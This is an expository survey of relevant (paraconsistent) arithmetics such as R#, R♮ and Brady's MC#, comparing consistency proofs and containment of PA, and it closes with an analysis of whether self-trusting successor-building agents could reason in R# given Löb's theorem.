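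Adding γ to R# as a rule would restore QRF and every other theorem of PA. Meyer and Restall (1999) add the rule to a related arithmetic in *“Strenge” Arithmetics*, but they see no great virtue in recovering PA so easily and say they would rather prove γ than impose it. If γ were added to R#, the finitary proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable would no longer work, because it depends on finite models in which γ does not preserve truth.

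## Stronger relevant arithmetics and what each gives up

Ideally, a relevant arithmetic fit to replace PA would have theorems that a machine could list, prove every theorem of PA, and have a finitary proof that it never proves 0 = 1. R# has the first and third of these features, but it doesn't prove QRF and so doesn't contain PA. Logicians have tried several repairs, but each gives up at least one of the three.

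### Why the three features compete

Suppose there were finitary proofs that a system S proves every theorem of PA and that S does not prove 0 = 1. Together they would prove PA consistent, because if PA proved 0 = 1, S would too. But if PA is consistent and can formalize all finitary reasoning, then by Gödel's second theorem PA's consistency has no finitary proof, so the two proofs cannot both exist.

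This rules out only a pair of proofs, so S could still have all three features if the only proofs that it contains PA were non-finitary. Meyer's original hope for R# was of this sort, since no finitary proof could have shown that γ is admissible.

A contrived example shows that the three features are compatible. Run through the proofs of PA, and add each arrow-free sentence they prove to R# as an axiom, but first calculate its value modulo 2 and discard it if the value is F. A machine can do all of this. Every axiom of the resulting system counts as true modulo 2, so the usual finitary proof shows that 0 = 1 is unprovable. If PA is consistent, the check never discards anything, and the system contains PA. (For any single arrow-free sentence A, PA can prove that if A, then A counts as true modulo 2. So if A has the value F, PA proves not-A.)

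Leaving out the check doesn't change the theorems and makes it obvious that the system contains PA, but the proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable is then no longer finitary. With or without the check, the system is of little use to a relevant logician, since the theorems it adds to R# still come from classical proofs.

The more serious proposals compare as follows. Each "no" in the last column assumes that PA is consistent and can formalize finitary reasoning.

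| System | What it is | Can a machine list its theorems? | Does it contain PA? | Is there a finitary proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Peano's axioms with classical logic | yes | yes | no |
| R# | Peano's axioms with the logic R | yes | no | yes |
| R## | R# with the ω-rule | no | yes | yes, with a reservation |
| E# | Peano's axioms with a related logic, E, and γ as a rule | yes | yes | no |
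| R♮ | R# with the axiom 0 = x′ → 0 = 1 | yes | yes | no |
| MC# | Peano's axioms, some of them as rules, with a weaker logic | yes | no | yes |

### R## and the ω-rule

R## is R# plus the ω-rule, which lets us infer "for all x, A(x)" from all its instances A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. For example, R# can prove QRF for each odd number separately but not for all of them at once. In R##, the ω-rule lets us infer the general statement from the separate cases.

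As Meyer notes, the finite models still work, because only n of the instances matter modulo n. The reservation in the table is that a proof in R## can have infinitely many lines, so it isn't one of the finite objects Hilbert wanted to reason about. Nobody could check the whole of such a proof, even though each step is easy to check.

With the ω-rule, R## proves every true arrow-free sentence. To see this, move each "not" inward until it applies only to equations, and then build the sentence up from its parts:

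- R# already proves every true equation between particular numbers, and the negation of every false one.
- If "A and C" is true, both parts are true, and R## can join their proofs.
- If "A or C" or "for some x, A(x)" is true, one part or one instance is true, and the whole follows from it.
- If "for all x, A(x)" is true, every instance is true, and the ω-rule collects the proofs.

R## proves no false arrow-free sentence either. If we read → as ⊃, all its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and all its rules preserve truth. So the arrow-free theorems of R## are exactly the arrow-free truths. They include the theorems of PA, assuming those are true. Applying γ to arrow-free theorems of R## never yields a falsehood.

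For the same reason, no machine can list the theorems of R##. With such a machine, we could decide any arithmetical sentence by waiting for it or its negation to appear. But Gödel's first theorem rules out a complete, consistent arithmetic whose theorems a machine can list.

Truth about numbers doesn't settle formulas that contain →, so Meyer needed a longer argument to show that γ is admissible for all of R##. Suppose R## proves A and "not-A or C" but not C.

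1. On the way up, Meyer extends R## to a theory T that still lacks C. T contains "D or E" only if it contains D or E, and if it contains every instance of "for all x, D(x)", it contains that sentence as well. The ω-rule is what allows T to have this last property.
2. T may be too big, because it may contain contradictions. So on the way down, Meyer selects a smaller set of sentences from T. An equation belongs to the smaller set if it is correct. The words "not", "and", "or", "for all" and "for some" work classically. An implication D → E belongs if T contains it and the smaller set doesn't contain D without E.
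3. Everything in the smaller set is also in T, and every theorem of R## is in the smaller set.
4. The smaller set therefore contains A and "not-A or C". Since "not" and "or" work classically there, it contains C, and so does T. But T lacks C, so the supposition was wrong.

This proof is not finitary. Building T takes infinitely many decisions about what to include, and no mechanical procedure makes them all.

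R## still doesn't settle every sentence in its language. Like R#, it neither proves nor refutes 0 = 2 → 0 = 1. Greg Restall objected to Meyer's description of R## as "true" arithmetic because it has such gaps. Meyer and Restall considered counting an implication as false whenever R## can't prove it, but the logic R prevents this. R# makes not-A equivalent to A → f. If A is 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, the proposal makes A false and not-A true, but it also makes A → f false, since R## can't prove that either.

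They therefore changed to E, the logic that Anderson and Belnap preferred for implications that hold necessarily. The proposal works in E, where 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 is false. E#, the version of their arithmetic whose theorems a machine can list, has γ as a basic rule. Because of γ, E# contains PA, but γ also brings back explosion, so there is no finitary proof that even one formula is unprovable in E#.

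### R♮ and the problem of fractions

An arithmetic also has to cope with fractions. Slaney sets three conditions for adding them:

- Ordinary reasoning about equality still works, including the replacement of equals by equals.
- a/b = c/d is equivalent to ad = bc, where b and d are not 0.
- The addition yields no new theorems about the natural numbers.

R# can't meet all three, as a short argument shows:

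1. 4/6 = 2/3 is a theorem, because 4 × 3 = 6 × 2.
2. Replacing 4/6 by 2/3 shows that 4/6 = 1/1 implies 2/3 = 1/1.
3. By the second condition, this means that 4 = 6 implies 2 = 3.

4 = 6 → 2 = 3 is not a theorem of R#, because 4 = 6 counts as true modulo 2 and 2 = 3 doesn't.

One could keep R# as it is and treat a/b = c/d as an abbreviation of ad = bc. Then 2/3 equals 4/6 modulo 2, and 4/6 equals 1/1, but 2/3 does not equal 1/1. Slaney finds such a theory interesting but hardly convincing as a basis for numerical reasoning.

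He thinks it more promising to let ad = bc imply a/b = c/d, with the converse holding only as an admissible rule. The finite models then give no useful information about fractions. If 0 = n, then n/n = 0/n, so the fraction 1 equals the fraction 0. Multiplying both by any fraction q gives q = 0, so the model has n natural numbers but only one fraction.

R♮ (read "R natural") strengthens the arithmetic of the natural numbers by adding the axiom 0 = x′ → 0 = 1 to R#. R# already proves that 0 = 1 implies every equation, so in R♮ any false equation implies every equation, including 2 = 3.

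The axiom is equivalent to the cancellation law that R# lacks, ax′ = bx′ → a = b. Suppose ax′ = bx′, where a exceeds b by a positive number d. Subtracting bx′ from both sides gives dx′ = 0. The left side is a successor, so the axiom gives 0 = 1, which implies a = b. Conversely, 0 = x′ is the same as 0 × x′ = 1 × x′, and cancelling x′ gives 0 = 1. According to Slaney, R♮ is the weakest extension of R# that can take on fractions and satisfy his first two conditions.

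The same axiom restores QRF. In R#, the case 2x + 1 = 0 leads only to f, but in R♮ it leads to 0 = 1, which implies every equation and therefore QRF.

Slaney's general proof shows that γ is admissible in R♮ for arrow-free formulas, meaning that if R♮ proves the arrow-free formulas "A or C" and not-A, it also proves C. It follows that R♮ contains PA.

1. By a result of Dunn, Meyer and Hugues Leblanc, some theory θ extends R♮ and lacks C. It contains a disjunction only if it contains one of the parts, and a universal statement whenever it contains every instance.
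2. In R♮ every equation between particular numbers is equivalent to 0 = 0 or to 0 = 1. Combining these with "not", "and" and "or" yields only six formulas that are not equivalent: 0 = 0, 0 = 1, 0 ≠ 0, 0 ≠ 1, "0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0" and "0 = 0 or 0 ≠ 0".
3. Quantifiers add nothing new in θ. The instances of D(x) fall into at most six groups of equivalent sentences, so "for all x, D(x)" is equivalent to a conjunction of at most six of them.
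4. The six values fit into a larger algebra in which all the theorems of R♮ count as true and C does not. In this algebra a formula and its negation never both count as true, and a disjunction counts as true only if one of its parts does. Since not-A counts as true, A does not. But "A or C" counts as true, so C must too, which is a contradiction.

(The theory θ may need names for extra numbers. Equations that use them cause no trouble, because R# proves that any two numbers are equal or one is larger.)

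R♮ does not have all three features. Slaney's proof does not settle this finitarily, because θ is infinite and no machine constructs it, but there is also a finitary proof that R♮ contains PA. Given a proof in PA, we move each "not" inward and replace t ≠ u by "t < u or u < t", so that the rewritten formulas contain no negation. If t = u and t < u, then 0 is a successor, which in R♮ implies 0 = 1. So a rewritten formula and its rewritten negation together imply 0 = 1, and hence any other rewritten formula. This makes γ derivable for rewritten formulas, and the rest of the PA proof can be translated line by line, much as in the translation into R# but without "or f". Since t < u implies t ≠ u, we can then recover the original theorem from the rewritten one.

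The argument about pairs of proofs rules out a finitary proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable in R♮. The only finite model left has a single number, 0, and four ordered truth values, of which the top three count as true. Every equation has the second-lowest value, and every negated equation has the third-lowest. An implication doesn't count as true if its right side has a lower value than its left, so 0 ≠ 0 → 2 + 2 = 4 is unprovable. The model therefore shows that R♮ doesn't prove everything, but it doesn't show that 0 = 1 is unprovable, because 0 = 1 counts as true in it.

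If PA turned out to be inconsistent, the sums of R# would remain correct, but R♮ would prove 2 + 2 = 5, because it proves whatever PA proves. R♮ is a better theory of numbers than R#, but it gives up not only a proof but also the guarantee about sums that made R# interesting.

### Brady's arithmetic of meaning containment

Ross Brady instead weakened the logic. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic, Based on a Logic of Meaning Containment* (Brady 2012), A → C holds only if the meaning of A contains the meaning of C. Brady objects that R# proves 0 = 0 → 100 = 100, although a statement about 0 doesn't contain one about 100. In his system, MC#, he therefore replaces the successor axioms with rules, such as inferring s′ = t′ from s = t.

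MC# also gives up several logical principles:

- **Excluded middle.** MC# assumes "A or not-A" only for equations. It follows for combinations of equations without quantifiers, but other cases need their own proofs.
- **Universal distribution.** MC# doesn't infer "A, or for all x, C(x)" from "for all x, A or C(x)", where A doesn't contain x. Brady's illustration is an infinite class in which every student either passed an introductory course or got special permission. There may be no procedure for establishing that they all passed the course, and none for finding one who got permission.
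- **Principles about →.** MC# lacks R's contraction axiom and A → ((A → C) → C). It also lacks ∀x(A → C(x)) → (A → ∀xC(x)), which Brady regrets, since he drops it only because his method of proof can't separate it from universal distribution.

In return, Brady offers a proof that MC# is negation-consistent, which he regards as finitary. It runs as follows:

1. MC# proves every true equation between particular numbers and refutes every false one. Meyer's finite models show that it never proves a false one.
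2. Every sentence gets two values, v and v*, each either true or false. For equations, both are true exactly when MC# proves the equation. "And", "or" and "for all" work as usual within each valuation. "Not" crosses over, so v(not-A) is the opposite of v*(A), and v*(not-A) is the opposite of v(A). For A → C, v is true if MC# proves the implication and neither valuation makes A true and C false, while v* is always true.
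3. If MC# proves A, then v(A) is true. If it proves not-A, then v*(A) is false.
4. If v(A) is true, so is v*(A). This holds for equations, and each way of building a longer sentence preserves it. So MC# never proves both A and not-A.

Brady also argues for the converse of step 3, that MC# proves every sentence for which v is true. If he is right, MC# proves "A or C" only when it proves A or proves C, so it can't prove "G or not-G" for Gödel's sentence G, because it proves neither G nor not-G. In *The Formalization of Arithmetic in a Logic of Meaning Containment* (Brady 2021), he defends this result and says that excluded middle should hold only where one of the alternatives has a proof. Adding universal distribution would bring back excluded middle for every arrow-free sentence and, with γ, all of PA. MC# thus avoids a conflict with Gödel's second theorem by not containing PA.

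The clause for "for all" causes the difficulty. If v makes "for all x, A(x)" true whenever every instance is true, then for arrow-free sentences v is truth about the ordinary numbers. The proof becomes the familiar argument that a system with true axioms is consistent, which also works for PA and isn't finitary. The converse of step 3 also fails on this reading. If it held, MC# would prove every true statement that a polynomial equation has no solution, so a machine could decide which equations have solutions, which Matiyasevich's theorem rules out.

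Brady reads the clause more strictly, as requiring that the truth of the instances be "recursively generated", and he allows that every instance might be true without this. But he explains the phrase to mean that A(0) is true and that A(m′) is true whenever A(m) is. In ordinary mathematics, this is equivalent to every instance being true. Brady replies, in effect, that one should reason about MC# in its own logic, where universal distribution fails. So his proof will persuade only people who already accept that logic, and it's doubtful that Hilbert would have called it finitary.

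Giving up excluded middle doesn't by itself make consistency easier to prove. Intuitionistic arithmetic also gives it up and proves a disjunction only when it proves one of the disjuncts, yet finitary reasoning shows that intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent exactly when PA is. The objection to Brady's proof doesn't affect the weaker result that 0 = 1 is unprovable in MC#, since that result needs only the finite models.

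In MC#, Brady recovers nearly all the opening theorems of Elliott Mendelson's textbook in their usual form, including the laws of addition and multiplication, the order of the numbers, and division with remainder. He can't, in general, recover the principle that if some number has a property, there is a least number that has it. Brady later restored it for properties that satisfy excluded middle, and used it to extend MC# from functions defined by simple recursion to those that require an open-ended search for a number.

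### The search for a system in between

When Friedman and Meyer showed in 1992 that R# lacks QRF, they asked for a system between R# and R## that formalizes arithmetic on relevant principles, has theorems a machine can list, and makes γ admissible in some natural way. They called the missing system R#½.

The demand for naturalness matters. If all the theorems of PA are true, adding the arrow-free ones to R# as axioms gives a system between R# and R## in which γ is admissible for arrow-free formulas, but nobody would call that system natural. R♮ is much more natural, but it isn't between R# and R##, because it proves 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 and R## doesn't.

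If someone found natural axioms for R#½ and could verify by calculation that they count as true modulo 2, the system would have all three features. The proof that it contains PA would then have to be non-finitary, like Meyer's proof for R##.

Logan and Leach-Krouse wrote in 2021 that there had been relatively little progress in almost three decades because of a lack of obvious candidates, and they proposed a way to generate some. Their approach treats two terms as the same expression if a simple computation turns one into the other, as it turns 2 + 2 into 4. This makes 2 + 2 = 4 an instance of t = t. The approach has many adjustable parts, and different settings give different arithmetics.

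The one system they worked out is too weak, as they admit. It doesn't prove 0 ≠ 1, and without real induction it can't prove (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) for all numbers. They conjecture that a richer set of computations would restore induction.

No one appears to have found R#½ since then. In 2024 Slaney listed as an open question whether γ is admissible for all of R♮, including formulas that contain →, and no answer seems to have appeared. He also left open how best to add fractions to R# itself so that equality between fractions is transitive and no new theorems about the natural numbers are created.

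## Could a self-trusting agent reason in R#?

The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described act only on proofs, and they build successors that do the same. The argument for having them reason in R# is short:

1. Such an agent needs assurance that its own proofs and its successors' proofs won't mislead it.
2. R# has a finitary assurance, which R# can even prove about itself.
3. So R# suits such an agent.

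No one seems to have published this argument or a reply to it. The theorems about R# credited below to Meyer or Slaney are their own results. The other theorems, and all the applications of R# to agents, are inferences from their work.

### What the finite models cover

Both premises are reasonable, but they concern different assurances. The forum wiki entry *Tiling Agents* explains trust as the ability to prove that any conclusion later agents reach will be true. An absolutely consistent system could still prove many falsehoods. The finite models show more than absolute consistency, but only for equations. Slaney describes the result as a guarantee that no proof in R# gives a term two different values.

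That is enough for some jobs. Suppose a successor has to report the total of 17, 25 and 15, and reports a number only after checking a proof in R# that the sum equals that number. It will never report 58, because 17 + 25 + 15 = 58 fails modulo 2, and every other wrong total also fails in some modulus. This holds however clever the successor is, and would hold even if R# contained contradictions. The agent could redo the addition instead, so the assurance is most useful when a proof is shorter than the calculation it replaces, as when a law of algebra settles a product of very large numbers.

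Most tasks require an agent to prove more than equations. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, for instance, needs a proof that an action scores at least as well as the default. If the default scores 12 and the action scores 9, the false claim to exclude is that 12 is at most 9, or "for some z, 12 + z = 9". That claim is true in every finite model, because numbers there wrap around as on a clock, so counting forward from 12 eventually reaches 9.

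If R# were contradictory, it would prove every such comparison. The finitary translation of PA into R♮ removes negation by replacing t ≠ u with "t < u or u < t". The same translation works in R# if "or 0 is a successor" is added to every line. A contradiction in R# would mean that PA proves 0 = 1, and R# would then prove "0 = 1, or 0 is a successor". Since 0 = 1 makes 0 a successor, R# would prove that 0 = z + 1 for some z. Multiplying by 3 gives 0 = 3z + 3, and adding 9 to both sides gives 9 = 12 + 3z, so 12 would be at most 9. The agent would approve of every action, just as it would if it reasoned in an inconsistent PA.

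In simple cases, the agent can avoid this problem by demanding proofs of two equations, one giving the action's score and the other the default's, and then comparing the two numbers with an ordinary program. The finite models cover both equations. But this works only if the agent can calculate the scores by adding and multiplying known numbers. It can't calculate the value of building a successor this way, because that value depends on what the successor will later discover.

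Claims that something never happens have the same problem as comparisons. Suppose the successor's job is to keep a machine running under a program that never halts. By Matiyasevich's theorem, the claim that a program never halts can take the form "this polynomial equation has no solution", which is a negated equation preceded by "for all". The formula f implies every claim of this form. If R# were contradictory, it would prove that every program runs forever, including one that halts at its first step, and the successor could install that program based on a correctly checked proof. Fallenstein and Soares's example of a safety claim, that the AI does not destroy the world at any time up to t, has the same form.

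### Reflection with ⊃

To approve a successor, the agent needs some instances of reflection. From here on, □A means that R# proves A. By Matiyasevich's theorem, □A can be written as the claim that a particular polynomial equation has a solution.

R# has two implications with which to state reflection. For the formula f, neither works unless PA is inconsistent:

1. Suppose R# proves □f → f. Since → implies ⊃, it also proves □f ⊃ f, which is "not-□f or f".
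2. This formula has no arrow, so PA proves it too.
3. PA also proves 0 = 0, which is not-f. It therefore proves not-□f, the statement that R# is negation-consistent. As we saw, that statement implies PA's own consistency, so PA can prove it only if PA is inconsistent.

For other formulas the two implications behave differently, and ⊃ is more permissive. For every arrow-free formula A, "not-□A or A" passes Meyer's test for dropping "or f", because □A is an equation with quantifiers in front and its negation passes. Meyer showed that PA and R# prove the same formulas among those that pass, so R# proves □A ⊃ A exactly when PA does.

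PA can formalize the finite-model argument for all moduli at once, so it proves "for all x and y, if R# proves that x = y, then x = y". R# therefore proves this too, with ⊃ for "if". In particular, R# proves □(0 = 1) ⊃ 0 = 1 but not 0 = 1, so Löb's theorem, stated with ⊃, is false of R#. If PA is consistent, it can't prove the corresponding theorem about itself, so R# improves on PA in this respect.

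The improvement doesn't extend to formulas that pass Meyer's test. Suppose A is such a formula and R# proves □A ⊃ A. Then PA proves it too. PA also proves that PA and R# have the same theorems among formulas that pass, so it proves "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, and so does R#. An agent reasoning in R# can therefore prove that a successor would be right that a program never halts only if the agent can already prove that the program never halts.

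| Kind of claim | Does R# prove □A ⊃ A? | If R# were contradictory, would it prove false claims of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Equation between particular numbers | always | no |
| Comparison of two numbers | only if the claim is true | yes, all of them |
| "This program never halts" | only if R# proves the claim | yes, all of them |

(The entries under □A ⊃ A assume that PA is consistent. R# can't prove reflection for a false comparison, because PA would then prove that R# never proves it, and that again implies PA's consistency.)

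An agent that reasons in R# with reflection for equations can approve a successor that adds columns of numbers.

1. The successor reports x only if R# proves s = x. The agent can establish this from the successor's code.
2. If R# proves s = x, then s = x.
3. So if the successor reports x, then s = x.

Chaining two ⊃ statements normally requires γ. That requirement causes no trouble here, because the conclusion, "for all x, the successor does not report x, or s = x", passes Meyer's test. PA proves it, so R# does too. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on without end, whereas an agent that starts with the theory T₇ can make only seven rewrites.

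However, line 3 is about what a program does, and every formula that passes Meyer's test follows from f. A contradictory R# would therefore prove line 3 about any successor, including one that reports totals at random. The finite models protect the sums that a well-designed successor proves, but not the agent's judgment that the successor is well designed. The agent could avoid relying on that judgment by accepting only successors whose checking code is identical to its own, symbol for symbol. That would be safe, but the agent could never improve the checker.

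### Löb's proof with →

An agent that reasons with → has a proper rule of modus ponens, so reflection in the form □A → A would be more useful to it. But Löb's argument applies again to reflection in this form.

The logical steps in the thirteen-line proof are modus ponens, chaining implications, and one step that is easy to miss. Lines 7 and 8 of the proof, rewritten with →, are □L → (□□L → □A) and □L → □□L, and line 9 is □L → □A. To get line 9, R first exchanges the premises in line 7, which gives □□L → (□L → □A). Chaining this with line 8 gives

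□L → (□L → □A).

The premise □L now occurs twice, as in the derivation in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023). R's contraction axiom reduces the two occurrences to one. The proof would fail here in a logic without contraction, such as Brady's, but this step and all the others are valid in R.

Meyer also defined a looser implication, "(A and 0 = 0) → C", and showed that it obeys modus ponens and the usual deduction theorem, which makes proving C from A equivalent to proving that A implies C. This implication lets a premise be used any number of times, so switching to it would not block the proof either.

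If Löb's theorem fails for →, either one of the conditions on □ must fail or there must be no sentence L. The conditions don't automatically hold in R#, because PA proves them with ⊃ and R# needs them with →. But they all hold if we replace □A with ■A, the formula "0 = 0, and (□A or f)". The parts added to □A make no difference in PA, and ■A resembles the provability formula at the end of Meyer's typescript.

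Formulas of this shape have a helpful property. If PA proves X ⊃ Y, then R# proves

(0 = 0 and (X or f)) → (0 = 0 and (Y or f)).

The proof starts from "not-X or Y or f", which R# proves by the translation from PA. The left side of the arrow implies 0 = 0, which implies every theorem, including that one. The left side also implies "X or f". Together these give "(X and not-X) or Y or f", and the first alternative implies f.

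The conditions on ■ follow:

- If R# proves A, then PA proves □A by calculation, so R# proves "□A or f" and therefore ■A.
- PA proves □A ⊃ □■A, so R# proves ■A → ■■A.
- PA proves that if R# proves A → C and A, then it proves C. So R# proves (■(A → C) and ■A) → ■C.

The last of these still has an "and" where Löb's proof needs a second arrow. In general, R does not let us turn (X and Y) → Z into X → (Y → Z). We can do so here because X and Y each imply 0 = 0, which implies the theorems X → X and Y → Y. So we have Y → (X → X), and exchanging premises gives X → (Y → X). We also have X → (Y → Y). Together these give X → (Y → (X and Y)), which lets us replace the "and" with a second arrow.

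The diagonal lemma also gives L, a formula of the form D → A, where D has the same shape as ■L and PA proves D and ■L equivalent. By the property above, D and ■L imply each other in R#, so L is equivalent to ■L → A.

So Löb's theorem holds in R# for this provability formula and the relevant arrow. If R# proves ■A → A, it proves A. The agent can have reflection only for sentences it has already proved.

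Writing □ as a bare polynomial equation instead of ■ doesn't help with equations between numbers. A bare polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers unless its variables all cancel, so □(0 = 1) has the value B in the three-valued model built on the complex numbers. Since 0 = 1 has the value F, the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is also F, and R# doesn't prove it. The same is true for every other false equation between numbers. The agent can prove reflection for equations when it is stated with ⊃, but has no rule for using it. The version stated with → comes with a rule, but is provable only for equations the agent can already prove.

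Reading □ as something other than proof doesn't help either. Ahrenbach points out that the theorem also applies when □ stands for knowledge, provided it meets the same conditions. Relevant logicians have also studied Löb's principle abstractly. *The incompleteness of RGL* (2001) concerns two systems that add the principle to a version of R with □ as a primitive symbol, and shows that the standard semantics for such logics doesn't fit them. Such results don't determine how R#'s own provability formula behaves.

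Classical logicians have tried to change □ as well. In J. Barkley Rosser's version, a proof of A counts only if no proof of not-A comes before it. PA can prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in this sense. *Visibility Theory* (2026) explains that such a □ must violate distribution or internal necessitation, since otherwise Löb's theorem would follow, and reports a 2020 result by Taishi Kurahashi that distribution can still hold. Internal necessitation then fails, but an agent needs something like it to reason about a successor that reasons about a further successor. Weakening internal necessitation slightly isn't enough, because *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves that Löb's theorem still holds under a weakened variant. In any case, an agent could use such a □ in PA without changing its logic.

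### Reasoning without γ

An agent in R# also can't make an inference that people make all the time. Suppose a gauge reads either 3 or 5, and a second instrument rules out 3. The agent calls the reading c and adds "c = 3 or c = 5" and c ≠ 3 to R# as axioms. It still can't derive c = 5, because both axioms can count as true when c = 5 doesn't. This happens on the clock with three numbers when c is 0. There c = 3 has the value B, so both axioms count as true, but c = 5 has the value F, because 5 leaves the remainder 2. The agent can derive only "c = 5 or f".

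The gap that keeps R# from proving QRF also affects reflection, which matters more for the agent. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* describes an agent called Lucy, who learns that another agent, Kurt, has proved a theorem in the formal system she uses. Suppose the system is R# and the theorem is "the total is 57". Lucy can prove that if R# proves the total is 57, then it is 57. She also knows that R# proves it. But the "if" is ⊃, so she can't infer that the total is 57, only that "the total is 57, or f".

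Someone who reasons about R# from outside has no such difficulty. If Kurt has a proof, the finite models show that the total is right. So Lucy's designers could safely let her accept any equation whose proof she has checked, or has good evidence that Kurt has checked. They could not give the same finitary assurance for a rule that let her infer an equation whenever R# proves that a proof of it exists, because R# might prove this when there is no such proof. For a false equation, this would contradict another theorem of R#, that the equation is unprovable, so the second rule is safe if R# is negation-consistent. But on the usual view of what counts as finitary, no one can establish negation-consistency by finitary means.

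### Getting the classical inferences back

Meyer didn't expect people to stop using γ. He distinguished formal derivations from "practical inferences", in which a number theorist reasons on the assumption that he is dealing with facts. He wrote that using γ in practice "may not be too bad", but that it has no place in the foundations because it makes every derivation depend on our intuitions about negation.

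This is sensible advice for a mathematician, who can reconsider if a practical inference leads to an absurd result. It is harder to apply to an agent that acts on whatever it derives. As we saw, with γ any contradiction in R# would lead to 0 = 1. If an agent applies γ freely, all its arithmetic therefore depends on the consistency of PA, so it may as well use PA.

The agent could apply γ selectively. Before inferring C from "A or C" and not-A, where A is a sentence, it can calculate the value of A modulo some fixed number n. If the value is F, then "A or C" counts as true modulo n only because C does, so the inference is safe modulo n. As long as the agent uses the same n throughout, it will never prove an equation that is false modulo n. But f has the value B in all the finite models, so this check never lets the agent drop "or f" and therefore doesn't recover QRF.

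The agent could also state denials more strongly. Meyer defined a second negation in R#, under which denying A means roughly that A implies 0 = 1. If the second instrument's report enters as c = 3 → 0 = 1, the agent can derive c = 5, because 0 = 1 implies every equation. Suppose the reading really is 5. The new axiom then amounts to 5 = 3 → 0 = 1, which fails modulo 2 but holds modulo every larger number. So the agent loses the clock of size 2 but can still use the others to rule out any false equation. In general, such a report eliminates only the clocks whose size divides the difference between the true reading and the excluded one, and any finite number of reports leaves infinitely many clocks. An agent that denied every false equation this way would lose every clock, as R♮ does.

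This seems the best of the repairs for observations, though Meyer didn't propose it for that purpose. It doesn't help with general reasoning about numbers, where the agent has to prove its denials instead of reading them off an instrument. For example, R# proves 0 ≠ 2 but not 0 = 2 → 0 = 1.

The agent could also use the translation from PA and carry "or f" through its reasoning. It would then lose no classical theorem, and the "or f" would mark results that have no finitary backing. But the agent eventually has to act, and "A or f" counts as true in every finite model whatever A is. If it acts on A after proving only "A or f", it is trusting PA.

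The last reply is to let the agent reason classically and use R# only to check results. It may search for proofs by any method, but it must have a proof in R# before it acts on an equation. The finite models then cover every equation it acts on, because they apply to any proof in R#, however the agent found it. In principle, the restriction doesn't rule out any true equation between particular numbers, because R# proves them all.

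For other claims, a classical agent doesn't need R# as its checker. PA proves the consistency of any system that keeps only finitely many of PA's axioms, and a consistent system that can do basic calculations never proves that a halting program runs forever. An agent that trusts PA can therefore use such a fragment as its checker and get an assurance about never-halting claims that R# can't give it. R# offers an assurance about sums that doesn't depend on trusting PA. The reply is therefore sound for an agent whose actions depend only on calculations, but an agent that needs more has a better classical alternative.

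### A tiling agent built on LP

Around 2015 a forum post, *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, tried LP, Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", which is another logic that tolerates contradictions. LP has the same three truth values as RM3 and the same tables for "not", "and" and "or". The draft's arithmetic, PA*, was meant to prove reflection for all its own sentences. An agent that reasons in PA* could then prove that whatever its successor proves is so.

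If PA* proves reflection for everything without proving everything, some step of Löb's argument must fail. The draft's author, when asked, wasn't sure which. One suggestion was that the principle "if A, and if A then C, then C" must fail for any conditional that supports reflection. Another was that the self-referential sentence L might be missing.

The author also remarks that a conditional that obeys contraction can't safely be combined with the T-schema, which equates each sentence with the statement that it is true. The problem is Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence K equivalent to "if K is true, then 0 = 1". The T-schema makes K equivalent to K → 0 = 1. Contraction then reduces K → (K → 0 = 1) to K → 0 = 1, from which we can derive K and then 0 = 1. R's arrow obeys contraction, so the draft's method isn't available for R#. The author thought that the conditional of RM3 might work,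 but it obeys contraction too, so the author's own objection applies to it.

The participants worried more about what the agent would do with contradictory conclusions. The agent takes an action once it proves that the action leads to its goal. In PA* it might prove this and also prove that the same action prevents the goal. The draft suggested that the agent could notice the contradiction and respond, but a commenter objected that the formalism gives it no way to notice.

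The commenter suggested a stricter condition, that the agent must prove both "if I do a, then G" and "it is not the case that if I do a, then not-G". The commenter expected this to bring back the old difficulties, because "consistently" is hard to express in a logic that tolerates inconsistency. The author thought the condition might work and that paraconsistent agents should have to meet it.

The condition probably doesn't solve the problem. In a logic that tolerates contradictions, proving the negation of a statement doesn't stop the agent from also proving the statement. R# has the same weakness when the goal is that some program never halts, because if R# were contradictory, an extra negated clause would be one more formula that follows from f. And if the conditional is ⊃, the second half of the condition is equivalent to "I do a, and G", so the agent would have to prove that it will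 take the action before it could decide to take it.

A commenter in the thread also asked, without getting an answer, whether there is some class of statements for which the agent's proof that an action will achieve its goal means that the goal really is achieved. The commenter suggested statements that every number has some checkable property, but didn't expect that to be right. R# allows a partial answer for a smaller class. If the goal is an equation between particular numbers, a proof in R# means that the equation holds.
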